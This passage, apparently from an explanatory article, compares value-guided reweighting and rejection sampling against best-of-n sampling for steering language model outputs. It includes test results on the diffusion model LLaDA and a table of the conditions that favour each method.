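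Madhow and colleagues combine the two ideas within each step of generation. The program draws a proposal from the base model and accepts it with a probability that grows exponentially with its soft value. This produces the same distribution as reweighting but needs only samples, so it also works when a model's owner doesn't reveal token probabilities. It is difficult to set the ceiling, the value at which acceptance becomes certain. If the ceiling is the highest possible reward and most proposals are 5 units below it (after multiplying by λ), the program rejects more than 99% of them. If the ceiling is too low, the program accepts good and excellent proposals equally often. Madhow and colleagues train a second network to predict a suitable ceiling from the text so far.

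In tests with a fixed prompt on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, reweighting matched best-of-n's results with 20% to 40% fewer queries to the model. Reweighting can also use, for example, 1.3 times the computation of a single answer, whereas best-of-n needs at least 2 times.

### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner provides only finished text | Best-of-n | Reweighting needs token probabilities |
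| The base model often succeeds | Best-of-n | A few draws are enough, with no network to train |
| Success is very rare, but unfinished text shows whether it is on course | Reweighting | Token-level coverage is much better than sequence-level coverage |
| A program can check finished answers exactly | Best-of-n, with steering first if success is rare | The check corrects errors in the value network |
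| The answer must stay within a few nats of the base model | Best-of-n | It gets nearly the best reward for its divergence |
| The value network is much smaller than the base model, and many people will use the system | Reweighting | It costs less than best-of-4, and training pays for itself |
| Hardware is idle and the full answer is needed quickly | Best-of-n | It writes all its answers in parallel |
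| People read the text as it appears | Reweighting | It can show each token at once |
| Users change the strength or the balance between known rewards | Reweighting | The same value networks serve every setting |
| The reward itself changes often | Best-of-n | A new reward needs no new value network |
| Answers contain thousands of tokens of reasoning | Block-wise selection with a weighted vote | Scoring every candidate token costs too much |
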